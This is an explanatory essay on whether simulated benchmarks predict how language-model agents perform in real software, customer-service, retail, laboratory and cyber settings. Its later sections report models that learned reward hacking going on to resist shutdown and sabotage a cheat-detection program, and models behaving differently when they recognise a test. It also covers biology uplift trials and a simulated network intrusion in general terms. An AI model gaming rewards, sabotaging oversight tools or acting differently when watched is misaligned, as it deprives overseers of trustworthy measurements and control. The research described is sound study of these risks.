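The advantage of the faithful small world depends on how closely it resembles the hospital. If the correlation between the two knacks were below about 0.37 instead of 0.8, the fifteen varied environments would be the better guide even for the hospital. The figures for variety also depend on the target being as similar to the fifteen environments as they are to one another. If all fifteen are logistics problems, an algorithm that seems generally capable may mostly be good at logistics.

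## Language-model agents in simulated and real tasks

A company that wants a language model to answer its customers or repair its software also has to choose between varied tests and a close imitation of the job. Developers often build the imitation from real material, such as faults in real programs, but they tend to leave out some of these five things:

- *Unclear goals.* The instructions tell the agent what to achieve.
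- *Human judgement of quality.* A program marks the result.
- *Real users.* A second language model plays the customer.
- *Opponents who respond.* Nobody resists the agent or tries to trick it.
- *Costly mistakes.* A bad decision loses points instead of money, and the next run starts afresh.

Researchers have since restored each of these, but often several at once, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the result.

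### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bugs from real open-source software projects. An agent reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and automated tests then check the result. In the real project, a *maintainer*, someone responsible for the code, would read the change and decide whether to accept it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with human review on 18 software tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to accept. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of those four,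 about a third of the time the original tasks took. The agent's work was therefore useful, but the test scores overstated how complete it was.

The researchers had not asked the projects' own maintainers. In a larger study published in March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 changes written by five models, the newest from September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and this time they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

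To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers accept its work on 30%. Its adjusted acceptance rate is 44%, so the gap between its pass rate and acceptance rate is 16 points instead of 30. In the study, the average gap was 24 points with the adjustment and 35 without it. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good work by a model as often as good work by a person.

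Even after allowing for inconsistency, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to fix the fault. But each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, so the gap between passing the tests and satisfying maintainers may be smaller in practice. METR did not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards.

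The automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI says that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that is also correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified found that at least 59.4% had tests with this flaw. METR's maintainers found it in only 1 of the 27 problems they checked. Much of the difference is probably due to sampling, because OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, and those are more likely to have faulty tests. The same benchmark can therefore overstate how much finished work an agent produces while understating its ability on the problems that look hardest.

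### Simulated customers

In τ-bench, a test of customer service, an agent handles requests for an airline or an online shop. It must follow the company's rules, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. A language model normally plays the customer.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks, and also tried 31 models in the role. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people but did better with most general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones. It did worse with four models trained to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues think those models had trouble following the instructions for their role.

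Simulated customers make the job easier by being clear and patient. Among people, 29% of messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers. Simulated customers also tended to give names and order numbers at once, while a person might say only that she needs help with a return. The designers had therefore removed things that make the task harder, whereas David Chapman complained that toy domains remove things that make a task easier.

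Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulator more realistic by telling the model to behave more like a person. Across 50 tasks, some of its habits became more lifelike and others less so, and its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

An earlier study suggests that simulated customers can be misleading in both directions. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 of the shopping tasks by running each one five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They took three tasks at each level of success, from none of the five runs to all of them. The average with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, which looks close, but the agreement was much worse at some levels:

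| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| Fourth level of six | 60% | 39.0% |
| Average of all six levels | 50% | 45.2% |

Chance probably explains part of the first row. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail it five times running in about a third of cases, so some tasks chosen because the agent failed them five times are easier than they look. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second row. The agent averaged about 68% on all the shopping tasks, so on tasks chosen because it scored 60%, it should score slightly higher on a second try, but it scored much lower. With only three tasks at each level, though, one unusual task could have a large effect on the results.

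The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers were a better guide to the first group. The same agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks also ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which of four models played the customer.

A program still marked the agent's work when people replaced the simulated customers. When Zhou and colleagues asked these participants whether the agent had succeeded, they said yes in about 71% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures. They were fully satisfied in only about 67% of those it had marked as successes. Customers were therefore no more likely to be satisfied when the agent passed the automatic check. Customers can also be wrong, since someone who receives a refund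 against the company's rules may leave happy, so a company that wants both satisfied customers and correct refunds has to measure each separately.

Zhou and colleagues suggest testing agents widely with simulated customers, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the agents' ranking stays the same. Neither study allows this comparison, because the human participants in each dealt with only one agent.

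### Running a shop

Mistakes can build up when an agent runs a business for weeks. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) has an agent manage one simulated vending machine, while a second agent stands in for the person who fills it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed well in its best run. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, it treated orders as delivered before they had arrived. It failed to stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist and sent notices that the business was closing.

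In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with real suppliers, customers and money. The shop lost money. Staff, who made up nearly all of its customers, persuaded the agent to give them discounts, and it sold some goods for less than it had paid. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

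Unlike the simulation, the office shop had real users, people who tried to get the better of the agent, and mistakes that lost real money. Anthropic also used a newer model than the one in the simulated runs described above. It is therefore unclear from the loss which difference mattered most, although the discounts suggest that an agent needs practice with customers who argue. The month in the office was also a single run, and results had varied considerably between simulated runs. The shop mostly stopped losing money after Anthropic gave it newer models and better tools, but Anthropic made these changes at the same time too.

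A simulation can include some of these costs. In *AutoVend* (October 2026), agents manage a network of vending machines and pay for a site visit every time they restock one. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that controlled stock by fixed rules. Without that comparison, a profitable agent might have seemed skilled. The program might not outperform agents in a real network, where a supplier might close or a customer might jam a machine in a way that no rule covers.

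### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, language models were beating experts on written biology tests. One leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could make use of such models. On written and computer-based problems, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

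In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with biology tasks in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. Beforehand, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted how many people in each group would complete the three core tasks.

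| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to complete the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result, but only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People with models tended to get further through the steps. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range for the written problems was 2.63 to 6.87. Anyone who had used the written results to predict the laboratory results would have expected too large a benefit, although accuracy on a test and success in a laboratory are different measures.

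In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues searched participants' conversations and notebooks for explanations other than the obvious one, that novices lack the manual skill for laboratory work. In one task, participants first had to choose materials from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with LLMs as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the bench.

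However, many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Those 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the others might have succeeded less often even with the right materials and method. The models had often given bad advice about a problem that required no laboratory skill.

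Restoring the physical laboratory also brought back users who don't know what to ask. Experts write test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, while novices may leave out a crucial detail and fail to notice when the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found a sign of this even on the written problems, where models working alone often did better than novices using them.

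The trial may also have understated what novices could do with more practice. One of its authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and that 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The models used in the trial are also now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is a reason to expect a larger benefit in a new trial, but novices would still have to carry out the models' better answers correctly in the lab.

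### When nobody says what matters

Even a hard test question shows what needs to be worked out. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) removes this help with 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. The agent receives the records that existed when the researchers had to make a decision, and must choose the next experiment without being told which records matter. Reilly and colleagues, who work for a start-up called Gamow Labs, score each answer on 20 to 22 points drawn from what the laboratory decided.

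The best agents in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, earned about 41% of the points. They interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they already had the necessary knowledge, which suggests that they had trouble working out which part of it applied, a task Rodney Brooks considered the hard part of intelligence.

The evidence is thin because each agent attempted only 20 tasks, once each. A laboratory's decision is also not always the best one, so an agent could lose points for a good idea that nobody at the laboratory had. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a larger set of 100 tasks, which uses raw experimental data because tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may leave out everyday ambiguity.

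A model can do much better in a real laboratory when people supply the goal. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks describes connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it helped to design more than 36,000 experiments. The cost of making a particular protein fell from a previous best of $698 a gram to $422. Ginkgo had in effect made the laboratory resemble a simulated task, because people chose the protein, the limits on the experiments and the measure of success, and robots did the work that had troubled the novices.

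It is hard to say how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. The biggest improvement came when the team gave it internet access and data-analysis tools, but they improved two of the biological ingredients at the same time.

### Networks that nobody defends

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One test requires 32 steps to fully compromise a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts, the first model to do so. But the network had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies use, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm.

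A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice. Suppose they have the same small chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, independently of the others, and shut the attacker out as soon as they do:

| Chance of noticing each step | Chance that the attacker finishes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 52% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 3% |

Defenders who notice one step in twenty would reduce a 30% success rate to about 6%. The Institute's result therefore shows that the model can carry out a long attack on a poorly defended network, but not how it would do against a well-defended one.

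The calculation assumes that the attacker carries on regardless. The test did not penalise noise, and the model might have acted more carefully if it had. Defenders also learn, so they may notice a second attempt sooner. An attacker may not care which company it breaks into, and with a 6% chance against each of 50 separate companies, it would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A government assessing the country's security therefore needs to interpret the same test result differently from a tester assessing one hospital's.

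### Learning to cheat

Safety researchers also use small tasks to find out how training can go wrong. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend, such as writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on about a thousand written examples of reward hacking in short, harmless tasks. The models then cheated in new tasks. Some, including GPT-4.1, also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scores, such as trying to avoid being shut down.

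The small tasks were artificial because the models copied examples of cheating written for them, whereas a model in ordinary training would have to discover a cheat and receive a reward for it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), Anthropic researchers took programming tasks from the company's real training and rewarded a model for passing the tests, whether or not it cheated. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other situations. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the program 12% of the time.

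The effect therefore went in the same direction under a more realistic kind of training. The setup was still simplified, because the researchers had picked tasks they knew a model could cheat on and had told the model about possible cheats beforehand. They also found that the effect depended on the instructions given during training. When these said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. An experimenter who had used only one set of instructions might have concluded that learning to cheat always leads to other misbehaviour, or that it hardly ever does.

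The usual safety training, which consisted of ordinary conversations, did not fully solve the problem. Afterwards, the model behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks as an agent, which a developer who tested only conversations would have missed.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model may infer that it is being tested from clues such as a company name that sounds invented or an opportunity to misbehave that is too convenient, because its training data includes a lot of writing about tests. If it then acts differently, its behavior in the test may not match its behavior at work. A robot on a grid doesn't have this problem, since it has no concept of a test and behaves the same way whether or not the grid is real.

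The possible error is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the share of test cases that the model takes for tests, *t* its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and *u* its rate in cases it takes to be real. The tester will measure

`m = r × t + (1 − r) × u`

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and 10% of the others. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is 2.8%, although the rate in real use would be close to 10%. If the tests are made more convincing and the model recognises only 40% of them, the measured rate rises to 6.4%.

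Realism is therefore another attribute that a tester can vary, like the rate of change in Tileworld. With the two measurements above, she can work out both unknown rates, which she could not do with a single test, however realistic. The measured rate rose by 3.6 points when recognition fell by 40 points, so it would rise by another 3.6 points, to 10%, if recognition fell to zero.

The method needs an estimate of how often the model recognises a test. Testers can ask the model or read the reasoning it writes before acting, but the model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Testers also have to make the tests more convincing without changing anything else. If they replace an invented company with a real one and the new task happens to offer fewer chances to misbehave, the measured rate of misbehaviour could fall even though the model recognises the test less often.

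Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. The model may treat a simulated theft as a harmless puzzle and try something it would refuse to do with a real bank account. If some models act more carefully when a task looks like a test and others act less carefully, the tests may even rank the models' safety in the wrong order.
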